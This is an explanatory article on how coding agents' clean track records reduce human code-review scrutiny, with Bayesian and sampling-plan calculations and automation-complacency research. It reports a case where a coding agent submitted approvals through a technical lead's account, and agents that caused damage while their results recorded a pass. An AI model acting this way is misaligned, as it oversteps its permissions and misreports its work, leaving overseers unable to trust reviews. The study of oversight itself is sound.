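# How trust earned from past coding-agent successes lowers reviewer scrutiny

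## Code review by humans and what falling scrutiny means

In code review, a programmer other than the author reads a proposed change to a program before it joins the main code. The practice grew out of code inspection, a more formal procedure in which team members with defined roles went through code together in meetings. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, count finding defects as only one goal of code review. Review also spreads knowledge of the code through a team and lets more than one person share ownership of it. On hosting sites such as GitHub, the author opens a pull request, a proposed set of changes that someone must approve. Reviewers comment on particular lines, the author revises, and the request is merged or rejected.

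Many pull requests now come from coding agents, AI systems that plan and make changes to software, running commands and tests as they go. An agent can write a change faster than a person can review it, but that review is usually the last check before the code goes into use. Developers who have seen an agent do good work tend to approve more of its changes and inspect them less. This may be justified or a mistake, and it can be hard to tell which from the developers' behaviour alone.

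### From request to merge

Suppose a developer at an online shop notices that the checkout sometimes applies a discount code twice, and asks a coding agent to fix it. The agent reads the relevant files, edits two of them, runs the tests and perhaps fetches a library from the internet. The developer can step in while the agent is still working. According to Anthropic's documentation, the Manual setting in Claude Code, the AI company's coding agent, makes the program stop and ask before most actions that edit files, run shell commands or reach the network. A shell command is a typed instruction to the operating system, such as one to list or delete a folder. The developer sees the proposed action in a permission prompt and allows or refuses it.

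Such prompts are becoming rarer because auto-approve settings let an agent act without asking a person before each step. One setting in Claude Code allows file edits without a prompt and leaves the developer to review the changes afterwards. In another, auto mode, a second AI model reviews the agent's actions instead of the developer and blocks those it classes as dangerous. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), new sessions on its individual and team plans would start in auto mode from 14 August 2026, and the company has since extended the default to most interactive sessions. New users will therefore see few prompts unless they ask for them.

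GitHub's agent, Copilot, opens a pull request, pushes its changes and requests a review when it has finished, according to GitHub's *Copilot coding agent* (2025). The reviewer can leave a general comment, approve, or request changes, and project administrators can require approvals before anything merges. GitHub's *Review output from Copilot* describes two further rules for Copilot's pull requests. The approval of the developer who asked for the work does not count toward the required number, so a colleague has to approve as well. By default, the project's automated workflows also do not run on the agent's changes until a person clicks to allow them. In the shop, that colleague may be the last person able to notice that the fix now rejects orders carrying two different codes, a case the tests do not cover.

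People still perform almost all merges of agent pull requests. In *Collaborator or Assistant?*, Chung and Hassan (2026) reconstructed the histories of 29,585 agent pull requests, nearly all from the middle of 2025, and found that automated accounts performed only 0.24% of the merges. About 90% of Copilot's pull requests went through a recorded review, while 76.5% of those from OpenAI's tools reached their outcome without one. Part of this difference comes from project rules rather than the tools, since it partly reversed when Chung and Hassan looked only at repositories that used both kinds of tool. Since September 2026, administrators have been able to let Copilot, acting as reviewer, submit an approval that counts toward the required number, though the option is off by default (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026).

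Evidence about permission prompts does not necessarily apply to the review of finished pull requests, or vice versa. A prompt interrupts the developer in the middle of a task, sometimes dozens or hundreds of times a day, and the developer has to judge whether a single action is safe. Someone reviewing a pull request has to judge whether the finished code is correct. The shop's developer could be right to allow every command the agent proposed, and the fix could still be wrong.

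Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans that the agent proposes before starting work. In the same announcement, which defends its decision to replace the prompts, Anthropic interprets the 97% as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it grants that most prompts probably concern safe, routine commands. A plan offers more to disagree with than a command that lists a folder, so the gap alone does not prove that people read plans more carefully. It does show that the approval rate for one kind of check can't be used to estimate the rate for another. Users who give up the prompts may still check the agent's work in other ways. Adobe and the self-driving company Nuro run agents in auto mode and have them return finished pull requests for review, and experienced Claude Code users auto-approve more but also interrupt the agent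 more often, according to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*.

### Scrutiny, approval, trust and reliance

Scrutiny is the effort a reviewer spends looking for faults in a change, and the approval rate is the share of reviews that end in approval. The approval rate can rise whether or not scrutiny falls. In a hypothetical case, a reviewer reads 100 agent changes in January, spends twenty minutes on each, and catches four out of five faults. Forty of the changes contain one fault that matters, and the reviewer approves every sound change. By June, either the agent's code has improved and the reviewer works exactly as before, or the code is no better and the reviewer has begun to skim.

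| | January | June, better code | June, less scrutiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes with a fault | 40 | 10 | 40 |
| Share of faults caught | 80% | 80% | 20% |
| Changes sent back | 32 | 8 | 8 |
| Changes approved | 68 | 92 | 92 |
| Faults reaching the main code | 8 | 2 | 32 |

The approval rate rises from 68% to 92% in both cases. In the middle column, scrutiny has stayed constant and the main code is safer than it was. In the last column, sixteen times as many faults get through as in the middle one. Counting comments does not help much to distinguish the two cases, because a reviewer who sends back eight changes will probably write fewer comments than one who sends back thirty-two, whatever the reason for the drop.

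Researchers cannot measure scrutiny directly from a log. *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026), a study of security-related agent pull requests, uses the hours between opening and closing a pull request, the number of comments and the number of review events as proxies. Factors other than scrutiny also affect all three. The hours include the time a request spends waiting in a queue. Chung and Hassan point out that a review event looks the same in the record whether the reviewer went through every line or spent thirty seconds typing "LGTM" ("looks good to me").

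Review records can understate or overstate how closely people check code. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) found no recorded review for 61% of some 33,600 agent pull requests in popular projects, but cautioned that maintainers may inspect a change without leaving a trace. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examined a period at Bashi AI, a London financial-technology startup, when all 263 merges into the main code had an approval from an account other than the author's. For 71 of them, the only approval was one that a coding agent had submitted through the account of Manji, the technical lead. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but had kept no record of which were which. Planting a known fault and counting how many reviewers find it measures scrutiny more directly than any of these logs.

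Trust is a person's expectation that the agent's work will be correct. It is calibrated when it matches how reliable the agent is for the task at hand. Reliance is acting on the agent's work without checking it, whether or not the person trusts it. Stated trust in agents is not high. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) asked 239 practitioners matched questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. Of these, 64.9% reported lower initial trust in the AI-written ones, and about 61% reported asking for more evidence before approving them. These answers describe only initial trust and what practitioners say they require, and trust that starts low can still grow considerably with experience.

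Reviewers can come to rely on code more without trusting it more, as when they approve a change they wanted to review more thoroughly. Newman and colleagues interviewed 24 developers at a large multinational software company and surveyed 2,590 more. Of the respondents who compared their current reviewing with how they reviewed before AI-assisted authoring, 47% said they more often gave a less thorough review than they had wanted to, while 19% said they did so less often. One interviewee said that "lots of people just rubber stamp PRs".

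Reviewers matched their effort to an author's reputation long before coding agents existed. Newman and colleagues' interviewees had long set the depth of a review partly by the author's seniority, expertise and past work. Some have stopped doing so because of AI, since they cannot tell how far the human who submitted a change has engaged with it. One now gives every pull request "the exact same scrutiny as if an intern has written the code". Earned trust therefore requires a reviewer who knows that a certain agent did the work and has seen it succeed before. Such a reviewer can draw on a clean record, meaning a run of past changes in which they noticed no failure.

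### Four explanations of thinner review

When a reviewer approves more of an agent's changes than before and writes less about each, the agent may have improved, the reviewer may have sensibly updated on its record, the reviewer's attention may have lapsed, or there may be more to review. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals rise with reviewing experience while comments fall, and considered calibration, workload and habituation as explanations. The paper acknowledges that it had no direct measure of the quality of the agents' code, so it could not rule out that the agents had improved.

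Improvement, the middle column of the table, requires no change in the reviewer. Developers replace the models behind coding agents every few months, and the failure rate (the probability that the next change contains a fault that matters) may drop each time.

A reviewer can reasonably come to trust an agent more even if the agent hasn't changed. Its failure rate may have been low from the first day, but the reviewer couldn't have known that in the first week and has learned it since. A reviewer who reasons this way chooses where to look less closely. At the shop, the colleague might skim a change to the wording of a help page but still read every line that touches payments, and would go back to close reading after a bad surprise.

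A reviewer whose attention lapses has not chosen to check less. They still intend to check the code, and may believe they are doing so, but they skim it without examining it. Researchers who study how people monitor reliable machines call a version of this automation complacency. In a review log, it looks the same as a reasonable decision to check less because of the agent's record, since both lead to fewer comments and more approvals. A missed fault isn't enough to tell them apart either, because anyone who checks less will miss some. The difference depends on which faults were missed and whether looking for them would have been worth the time.

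Of the explanations for falling scrutiny, workload has the clearest numerical support. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. The volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level while the pool of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so the load on each reviewer roughly doubled. The share of pull requests that received a review with a human-written comment fell from about 39% to about 21%. The median reviewer still wrote about three reviews with comments a month, but gave roughly twice as many approvals without comment. This would be expected if reviewers had a fixed amount of attention and more pull requests to review.

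Other details in the same data are hard to reconcile with the idea that the agents' record drove the change. After the mandate, pull requests that the company labelled as AI-made drew about 9% more human comments than others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. If reviewers had come to trust the agents more than they trusted their colleagues, they should have written fewer. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports similar evidence on a larger scale. Human comments per thousand changed lines fell for all types of pull request, including those with no detectable use of AI. AI use can escape detection, and the ratio drops if reviewers write the same comments on longer changes, but a general decline is still hard to attribute to trust in agents alone.

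At the company that He and colleagues studied, the share of pull requests that undid earlier changes did not rise as review became thinner. This is consistent with agents improving and reviewers sensibly adjusting their trust. But a team undoes a change only after someone notices a problem, so a silent defect, one that passes the available tests and can be found only by deliberate checking, may stay in the code for a long time without being counted.

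Several of the explanations can hold at once, and in a busy team they probably do. Over half a year, the shop's agent might get a better model, make half as many mistakes and send three times as many pull requests. The colleague, having seen fifty good ones, then skims the short ones on purpose and the long ones because it is late in the day. The rest of the text compares the explanations using several kinds of evidence, each with different strengths. Planting faults holds the quality of the code fixed, so improvement in the agent can't explain a change in scrutiny. Records that follow one reviewer for months can show a response to experience, but they seldom show whether the quality of the code justified it. How much a clean record should count is partly a matter of probability, and a reviewer can work out that part before seeing any data on how people behave.

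## How much checking a clean record justifies

Whether a reviewer should read an agent's next change closely depends on how likely the change is to contain a fault, how likely a close reading is to find it, how much harm the fault would do if it got through, and how much time and effort the reading would take. A clean record is evidence about only the first of these, so it can't settle the question alone.

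### Updating on changes known to be sound

Suppose the colleague who reviews the shop's agent starts out expecting about one change in ten to contain a fault that matters, but isn't sure. Bayesian statistics represents this belief as a prior, a probability distribution over possible failure rates before any evidence comes in, and updates it as results arrive. For a series of successes and failures, statisticians often choose a beta distribution as the prior, according to *Bayesian Statistics* (2024), a review for reliability engineers. The distribution's two parameters work like counts of failures and successes already seen. A Beta(1, 9) prior is like having seen one faulty change and nine sound ones, so its mean is 10%.

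If the true failure rate is p, the agent produces n sound changes in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Such a run is much likelier when p is low, so seeing one shifts belief toward low rates. With a beta prior, the calculation reduces to counting. After n changes that someone has fully checked and found clean, the distribution becomes Beta(1, 9 + n), and the expected failure rate is

1 / (10 + n).

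Ten clean changes lower the estimate from 10% to 5%, and ninety lower it to 1%. A faulty change adds one to both the top and bottom of the fraction. If the reviewer has seen fifteen clean changes and the sixteenth is faulty, the estimate rises from 4% to 2/26, or 7.7%, and it takes 24 more clean changes to get back to 4%.

In *Verification Learning Theory*, Trattner (2026) proposes nearly the same formula to describe how people judge an AI assistant. In the theory, perceived reliability is a weighted average of the accuracy people were told to expect and the accuracy they have observed, and people check less as perceived reliability rises. If the stated accuracy is 90% and counts for as much as ten observations, the formula gives exactly the estimate above. Trattner has so far only simulated the theory. It assumes that people get an independent explanation after every answer showing whether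 the assistant was right, which code reviewers seldom get.

### When an inspection pays for itself

An inspection is worth making when the loss it prevents on average is larger than its cost:

failure rate × chance of catching the fault × loss > cost of inspecting.

If an inspection costs $50 of the reviewer's time and catches 60% of faults, and a fault that gets through costs the shop $2,000, then inspecting a change from an untried agent with an estimated failure rate of 10% prevents an average of 10% × 60% × $2,000 = $120 in losses, well above the $50 cost. The cost equals the losses prevented at a failure rate of 50 / (0.6 × 2,000) = 1/24, or about 4.2%. The estimated failure rate falls to 1/24 after 14 clean changes, so the reviewer may stop inspecting after 15.

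If the fault would cost $200,000 instead, the balance point falls to 1/2,400, and the reviewer needs about 2,400 clean changes before they stop checking. An agent that sends ten changes a week reaches 15 within two weeks but takes more than four years to reach 2,400. The agent and the reviewer are the same in both cases, so whether a drop in scrutiny is reasonable depends on what the changes put at risk.

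*When Is a Memory Safe Enough to Act On?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes this point about AI agents that act on stored information. An agent that saved a customer's address sixty days ago can use it unchecked to send printed documents, but should confirm it before shipping something valuable, even though the address is equally likely to be out of date in both cases. The paper also stresses an older result from decision theory, that a check has value only if it can change what happens next. A reviewer who would approve a code change whatever they found gains nothing by inspecting it.

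Wang and colleagues prove that when checks are unreliable and the possible loss is large enough, the best choice is to decline without checking. In the $200,000 case, about 100 of 1,000 changes from an untried agent contain a fault. The inspection catches 60 of these, so 40 of the 940 changes that pass are faulty. That is about 4.3%, or an average loss of roughly $8,500 per approved change. Unless merging the change is worth more than that, the reviewer should send it back unread and ask for something safer, such as a smaller change with better tests.

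The inspection rule doesn't count what a reviewer learns from each check about later changes. After 15 clean changes, the reviewer in the $2,000 case could stop inspecting, but would then learn nothing more. Finding a fault in the next change would have raised the estimate to 7.7% and justified inspecting again. A reviewer who expects hundreds more changes from the same agent should therefore continue somewhat beyond the break-even point, depending on how many changes are coming.

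The rule also treats an inspection as all or nothing. In *Counting the Bandages* (2026), 540 separate Claude Code sessions reviewed AI-written drafts, and almost every one checked either nothing or everything. They switched from one to the other near the error rate at which, by the figures in the prompt, a full check took as much time as it was expected to save. At an error rate of 5%, a full check took 27 minutes and skipping it lost an expected 30, and reviewers checked every line in 54% of the reviews. This behavior fits the simple rule well, but it was not the best policy, because a reviewer caught a third of the planted defects with a single lookup.

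When partial checks help, a sensible reviewer reduces effort gradually. Suppose the $50 inspection takes thirty minutes, and each extra minute finds the same proportion of the remaining faults. With a $2,000 loss, the best reading time is about 43 minutes for the agent's first change, 20 minutes after ten clean ones, 12 minutes after fifteen, and zero after about 27. Each halving of the failure rate cuts the reading time by 23 minutes. The evidence can therefore justify a slow decline in reading time, even when there is no obvious moment at which the reviewer decided to trust the agent.

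### Starting beliefs and the rule of three

The answer of 15 clean changes depends heavily on the prior. A reviewer who also expects a 10% failure rate, but bases this on a hundred earlier changes from a similar agent, would start from Beta(10, 90). The estimate after n clean changes is then 10 / (100 + n), which falls below 1/24 after 141 clean changes. A reviewer with hardly any basis for the 10% might start from Beta(0.1, 0.9) and could stop after two. All three reviewers started out expecting the same 10% failure rate.

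Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, study what to do when an assessor can't justify a complete prior. The assessor states only what the evidence supports, for instance that the failure rate is at most 5% with 90% confidence. The method then uses whichever prior fits this statement and gives the most pessimistic prediction. Here, that prior puts all 90% of the probability at a failure rate of exactly 5%, so no clean record of any length can bring the estimate below 5%. Since that is above 1/24, the shop's reviewer would never stop inspecting $2,000 changes. The method is intended for safety-critical software, such as the protection systems of nuclear power plants, and most web shops would find it far too strict. But it shows how much of the reassurance in the simple formula comes from assuming, before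 any evidence, that very low failure rates are quite likely.

A rule of thumb from medical statistics requires no prior. If an event has not occurred in n independent trials, the upper limit of the 95% confidence interval for its probability is about 3/n. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended this "rule of three" to surgeons in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (1995). Some surgeons were reporting no deaths or complications in their series of keyhole operations. The 3/n figure approximates the solution for p of (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. An agent that fails on 1% of changes would complete 300 without a fault slightly less than 5% of the time, so 300 clean changes put the upper limit on its failure rate at about 1%, with 95% confidence.

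A short clean record proves very little. *No Task Fails Every Time* (2026) ran AI agents repeatedly on office tasks and counted the runs that did damage. Many of the tasks had no damaging runs out of eight, but the 95% confidence interval for the damage rate on each of them still extended to 37%. With sixteen harmless runs, it extended to 21%.

Lowering the bound on the failure rate tenfold takes ten times as many clean trials. A table in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software* (Ladkin and Littlewood, 2015) runs from 30 trials for a rate below 10% to 30,000 for a rate below 0.01%, and 99% confidence takes about 50% more. *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (Butler and Finelli) concludes that statistical methods cannot establish the reliability of software on which lives depend, because they would require too much testing.

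The bound and the Bayesian estimate can lead to different decisions. After 300 clean changes, the rule of three allows a failure rate of up to 1%, while the formula 1 / (10 + n) gives about 0.3%. If a fault would cost $10,000, the break-even rate is 0.83%, so a reviewer who uses the bound keeps inspecting and one who uses the estimate stops. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that basing decisions on 95% bounds to be cautious can backfire, and that it is "better to be candid than conservative". On this view, the reviewer should put the caution into the prior and the loss, where others can see and dispute it. That seems right for ordinary code, but less convincing where a failure would be catastrophic and nobody has good grounds for a prior.

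### Faults that nobody notices

So far we have assumed that the reviewer knows which past changes were sound. According to Ladkin and Littlewood, drawing any statistical conclusion from a failure-free history requires, among other conditions, that the people keeping the record detect every failure. Code reviewers rarely come close to doing so, and a clean record shows only that they noticed no fault.

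A reviewer who knows the share of faults that would come to light, d, can easily correct for the hidden ones. A change looks clean with probability 1 − dp rather than 1 − p, because hidden faults also look clean. If only 20% of faults would be noticed, an apparently clean change provides roughly a fifth as much evidence as a fully checked one. With the same Beta(1, 9) prior, 100 such changes leave the estimate near 3.5%, not 0.9%.

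| Share of faults that come to light | Estimate after 50 apparently clean changes | Estimate after 100 | Apparently clean changes needed before stopping, $2,000 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1.7% | 0.9% | 15 |
| 60% | 2.5% | 1.4% | about 25 |
| 20% | 5.2% | 3.5% | about 75 |
| 0% | 10% | 10% | never |

The 60% row applies to the $50 inspection. If those inspections are the reviewer's only evidence, the reviewer needs about 25 clean results before stopping, not 15. In the $200,000 case, the reviewer needs about 4,000 instead of about 2,400. The earlier figures hold only if something else, such as months of use by customers, has since revealed the faults that the inspections missed.

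Agents can also do harm on tasks they appear to complete. One task in *No Task Fails Every Time* led to damage in 4 of 32 runs, though the results record a pass for all 32. A reviewer who checked only for passes would have counted 32 clean runs and estimated the damage rate at 2.4%, when the observed rate was 12.5%.

A clean record becomes even weaker evidence when the reviewer stops checking. Suppose the reviewer inspects 15 changes, finds them all sound, and approves the next 85 without reading them. No faults appear, so the reviewer counts 100 good changes and estimates the failure rate at 0.9%. If faults in the unread changes would have stayed hidden, those 85 approvals carry no information and the estimate should still be 4%. A 4% failure rate justifies skipping the $50 inspection only when a fault would cost less than about $2,100, while 0.9% seems to justify it for losses of up to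 about $9,200. The reviewer began by reasonably skipping inspection where a fault would cost little, but the unread approvals lead the reviewer to skip it where a fault would cost much more.

When reviewers check less, they find fewer faults, so the record looks cleaner and seems to justify checking even less. This can happen without laziness or wishful thinking, when a reviewer otherwise applies the formula perfectly but counts all approved changes instead of only the fully checked ones.

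Outside feedback can interrupt the loop. Customer complaints, server crashes and bugs found by other developers bring more faults to light, provided that someone traces them to the agent's change. An approval from last spring is therefore better evidence than one from yesterday, because any faults in the change have had longer to appear. Outside feedback helps least with faults that produce no symptoms, such as a security hole that nobody has exploited yet.

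*Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) models an auditor who learns whether a decision was wrong only by reviewing it. An AI system proposes a series of decisions, each with a confidence score, and the auditor chooses which ones to review. An error gets through only if the auditor skips that decision. The aim is to review as few decisions as possible while controlling the overall error rate. The confidence score helps the auditor choose, but it is only a proxy for reliability, and an auditor who never reviewed high-scoring decisions could not find out that the scores had stopped being accurate.

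### Sampling instead of stopping

Factories faced a similar problem, and in 1943 Harold Dodge, a pioneer of statistical quality control, published a plan for deciding how many items to inspect as they come off a production line. *Acceptance Sampling of Discrete Continuous Processes* (Hryniewicz, 2011) describes the plan. The inspector checks every item until i in a row are sound, then checks only a fraction f, chosen without bias, for example by picking each item with probability f. As soon as a sampled item is faulty, the inspector goes back to checking every item until another i in a row are sound.

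For a reviewer of agent changes, a plan with i = 50 and f = 10% would mean reading the first changes in full until fifty in a row were clean, and then reading one in ten at random. If 1% of changes are faulty, it takes an average of about 65 changes to get a clean run of fifty, because a fault sometimes restarts the count. The sampling that follows lasts 1 / (0.1 × 0.01) = 1,000 changes on average before a sampled one is faulty, and the reviewer reads 100 of those. Altogether, the reviewer reads about 165 of every 1,065 changes, or 15.5%. Dodge's formula gives the share directly for any fault rate p:

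share inspected = f / (f + (1 − f)(1 − p)ⁱ).

| True fault rate | Share of changes inspected | Share of merged changes with a fault |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10.5% | 0.09% |
| 1% | 15.5% | 0.84% |
| 4% | 46% | 2.2% |
| 10% | 96% | 0.44% |

These figures assume that inspections find every fault and that a sound change replaces each faulty one. The reviewer doesn't need to estimate the fault rate, because the plan adjusts the amount of checking to the agent's results. A bad agent rarely produces fifty clean changes in a row, so it stays under almost full inspection, while a good one soon reaches the 10% level. The worst case is an agent in between, with a fault rate of about 4%, which leaves about 2.2% of merged changes faulty. Dodge called this maximum the average outgoing quality limit, and the inspector can set it in advance by choosing i and f.

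Imperfect inspection weakens the plan, as it weakens the clean record. A reviewer who catches only 60% of faults reaches a clean run of fifty more easily and returns to full checking less often. At a true fault rate of 1%, the share of changes inspected drops from 15.5% to about 13%, and 0.92% of merged changes contain a fault. *A Criterion to Limit Inspection Effort in Continuous Sampling Plans* (1958) notes that an inspector has to class every item as defective or not. This is easier with machine parts than with code, where two good reviewers may disagree about whether something is a fault.

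By the simple inspection rule, much of this sampling is wasteful. For an agent with a fault rate of 0.3%, each $50 inspection prevents only $3.60 of losses in the $2,000 case. If reviewers read one change in ten, the shortfall averages less than $5 across all changes, which works like an insurance premium against the agent getting worse. But if the agent suddenly deteriorates, an average of nine faulty changes will get through before one is sampled. Reading three in ten would reduce that average to between two and three.

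Under the original plan, a single fault sends the inspector back to checking everything, which makes staffing difficult, so later statisticians modified it. In one version that Hryniewicz describes, the inspector keeps sampling after a first fault and returns to full inspection only if another turns up soon after. In another, the sampling rate falls in several stages as the good record grows. The second version resembles what reviewers say they do with trusted colleagues, except that the stages and the conditions for returning to heavier inspection are fixed beforehand.

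The sample must also be random to show how often the changes left out fail. A reviewer who reads only the changes that look risky will probably catch more faults per hour, but can't tell from them how often the harmless-looking ones fail. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* proposes that auditors of AI research choose cases by importance, by novelty, by automated signs that no human reviewed the work, at random, or by a mixture of these. A mixture makes sense for code review, with reviewers reading every change that touches payments and a random tenth of the rest.

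### Checkpoints inside a single task

Dodge's plan spreads checks across finished changes, but a developer supervising an agent as it works must decide how often to check during a single task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and editing images. When the final result looked wrong, people usually reviewed the steps from the beginning, found the first mistake, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

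Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a model that chooses checkpoints to minimise the time a task takes. Each check takes time, but when checks are rare, an early mistake spoils all the later steps, leaving the user more to search through and the agent more to redo. The model works backwards from the last step. At each point in the task, it calculates how long the rest would take on average with the next check at each possible place, and picks the fastest option.

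In a simulated image-editing task with sixteen steps, the model placed a check after nearly every step when the agent got each step right 70% of the time or less. Above 80%, the number of checks fell rapidly, and at 99% only the final check remained. A 70% agent has about a one in three chance of getting three steps in a row right, so letting it continue without checks usually means redoing work. At 99%, the expected rework is too small to justify stopping to check.

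An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time completes a sixteen-step task without error only about 85% of the time. Roughly one task in seven still ends with something wrong, so the final check matters. The model includes that check whatever the agent's record, under its assumption that the user wants the task finished correctly. It therefore supports turning off permission prompts for a reliable agent and reviewing the finished pull request, but not skipping that review.

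Zhou and colleagues also tried the schedule on 48 people, who monitored simulated agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5% less time with checkpoints placed by the model than with a single check at the end, and 81% of participants preferred them. The time saved was about 29% for early mistakes and almost nothing for those in the middle, while tasks with late mistakes took 4.5% longer. Zhou and colleagues kept the agent's accuracy fixed within each type of task, so the experiment did not test how a schedule should change as a record grows. They propose adjusting the schedule with the same kind of beta updating, starting with a cautious estimate and spacing out the checks as successes accumulate.

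The model accounts only for time, not for the harm done by a wrong flight or a deleted file. It also assumes that people recognise a mistake when they look at it. In the preliminary study, participants missed an error in 5 of 40 trials. People would presumably miss more in code, where a result can look right and still be wrong.

### What the calculations take for granted

All of these calculations assume a stable failure rate, similar tasks, independent failures and known losses. Coding agents may violate any of these assumptions, and how badly is an empirical question. The calculations can show how much is at stake.

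*Continuous Sampling Procedures Without Control*, by Derman, Johns and Lieberman, defines a production process as being in statistical control when each item is equally likely to be defective, independently of the others. Dodge assumed this, but Lieberman (1953) proved in *A Note on Dodge's Continuous Inspection Plan* that the plan still guarantees a limit on faulty output without the assumption. For i = 50 and f = 10%, the limit rises from about 2.2% to 15%. In the worst case, which Hryniewicz attributes to an omniscient "evil demon" trying to outsmart the inspector, the process turns out fifty perfect items under full inspection and then only faulty ones. On average nine of these get through before the sample includes one, so nine items in every sixty are faulty.

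An agent can change at a bad moment without being malicious, such as when a developer replaces the model behind it. The clean record then belongs to the old model and is weaker evidence about the new one. A reviewer who counts each old change as a tenth of a new one would count 100 clean changes as ten. The estimate would rise from 0.9% to 5%, and inspection would become worthwhile again in the $2,000 case.

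A record also supports predictions only about work like the work that produced it. Ladkin and Littlewood insist that future inputs must follow the same distribution as past ones, and that "similar" is not good enough. They describe a developer who assured assessors that some software did not depend on satellite navigation signals in any way. When the assessors jammed the signals, the software soon stopped working as intended. No amount of trouble-free operation with the signals present would have revealed the dependence. At the shop, fifteen clean changes to the help pages are good evidence about the next help page change but very little evidence about a checkout change, so the reviewer would do better to keep separate counts.

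A clean record is weaker evidence if failures come in clusters. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, model this with two parameters, the overall failure rate and the probability that one failure is followed by another. If an agent fails on 5% of changes and its failures are independent, it has a 0.6% chance of producing 100 clean changes in a row, so a run of that length is strong evidence against a 5% failure rate. Suppose instead that the overall rate is still 5%, but after each failure the next change fails with probability 90%, perhaps because the agent has misunderstood some part of the system and keeps working on it. The chance of 100 clean changes in a row is then about 56%, so the same record is very weak evidence against a 5% failure rate. If failures never stopped once they started,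 100 clean changes would count as a single trial.

The loss is usually the hardest number to know. The $2,000 in the example could be an average in which 99 in 100 faults cost $500 and one in 100 costs $150,000. A reviewer who has seen a few dozen faults has probably seen only $500 faults and would use that figure. The break-even failure rate then becomes 50 / (0.6 × 500), or about 17%. Since that is above the 10% the reviewer started from, a reviewer following the rule would approve even the agent's first change without inspecting it.

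## Laboratory studies of people monitoring reliable automation

The inspection rule gives the amount of checking that an agent's record justifies. Since the early 1990s, psychologists have measured how much people actually check a machine that nearly always works. They did this mostly with aviation in mind, because autopilots had turned pilots into monitors of the system flying the aircraft.

According to automation-complacency theory, people who monitor a reliable automated system while doing other work give it too little attention and so miss its failures. This can happen even to diligent people, because attention is limited and manual tasks need it constantly, while a machine that has worked for the past hour seems to need none. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley called such overreliance misuse and contrasted it with disuse, the neglect of automation that would have helped. False alarms commonly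 cause disuse. A code reviewer can make either mistake, by approving an agent's faulty changes or by sending back sound ones because of one bad experience.

### The 1993 experiment

*Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence for the theory. Forty people operated a simple flight simulation on a personal computer for four half-hour sessions. In the main experiment, each person had to keep the aircraft on target by hand, manage the fuel and monitor the engines at the same time. An automated routine normally dealt with engine malfunctions, but it sometimes failed to, and the person then had to notice and step in.

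Bagheri and Jamieson later copied the design as closely as they could in *Considering Subjective Trust and Monitoring Behavior in Assessing Automation-Induced "Complacency"* (2004). Participants steered with a joystick and pumped fuel from supply tanks to replace what the engines burned. Four gauges showed the state of the engines. Sixteen times every ten minutes, a gauge moved to an abnormal value, and the automation usually reset it. When it didn't, the participant had ten seconds to respond before the gauge reset anyway. Nobody told participants when they missed a failure.

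The automation handled either 87.5% or 56.25% of the malfunctions. For some people this rate stayed constant, and for others it switched between the two levels every ten minutes.

| Automation | Failures per ten minutes | Failures in two hours |
|---|---|---|
| Constant, high reliability | 2 | 24 |
| Constant, low reliability | 7 | 84 |
| Alternating | 2 and 7 in turn | 54 |

In the 1993 experiment, people detected 82% of the automation's failures when its reliability varied but only 33% when it was constant. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. When monitoring the engines was the only task, people detected nearly every failure, whether or not the reliability varied. They could clearly spot a bad gauge reading, so they missed failures in the main experiment because they had to divide their attention.

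At a detection rate of 33%, someone monitoring automation with constant, high reliability would have caught about eight of 24 failures. Unless told about the other sixteen, that person would have remembered only eight failures in two hours. A code reviewer has the same problem with hidden faults, except that the failures missed in the laboratory were visible on the screen.

Parasuraman and colleagues (1993) found no significant difference in detection between the constant high and constant low reliability groups. This fits badly with the idea that people relax because a machine has earned their trust. The low-reliability automation failed on almost half of the malfunctions, so it is hard to see how anyone could have learned to trust it. Both groups used automation whose reliability stayed the same for two hours. The results are therefore better evidence that unchanging automation lowers vigilance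 than that successful automation does.

### Waiting for a single failure

Even the reliable automation in that experiment failed every five minutes on average, far more often than an autopilot does. In *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure*, Molloy and Parasuraman (1996) had the automation fail only once in a 30-minute session, in either the first or the last ten minutes. Some participants did a simple monitoring task, some did only the more complex engine-monitoring task, and others did the engine-monitoring task alongside other tasks.

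Among people with several tasks, more noticed an early failure than a late one. The theory predicts this, since a late failure follows a longer run of correct operation. But the same thing happened with the simple task, and psychologists have a more general explanation, the vigilance decrement. For over seventy years, they have found that people get worse at detecting rare signals the longer they watch for them. People may have missed the late failure because they were tired or bored, not because twenty minutes without a failure had convinced them that the machine was reliable.

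People who monitored the complex task with no other tasks noticed the failure equally well whether it came early or late, so a longer clean record did not make them measurably worse at noticing it. Their situation is closer to that of a reviewer who sets aside an hour for one pull request than to that of someone reviewing between meetings, though finding a fault in code takes more than seeing that a gauge is wrong.

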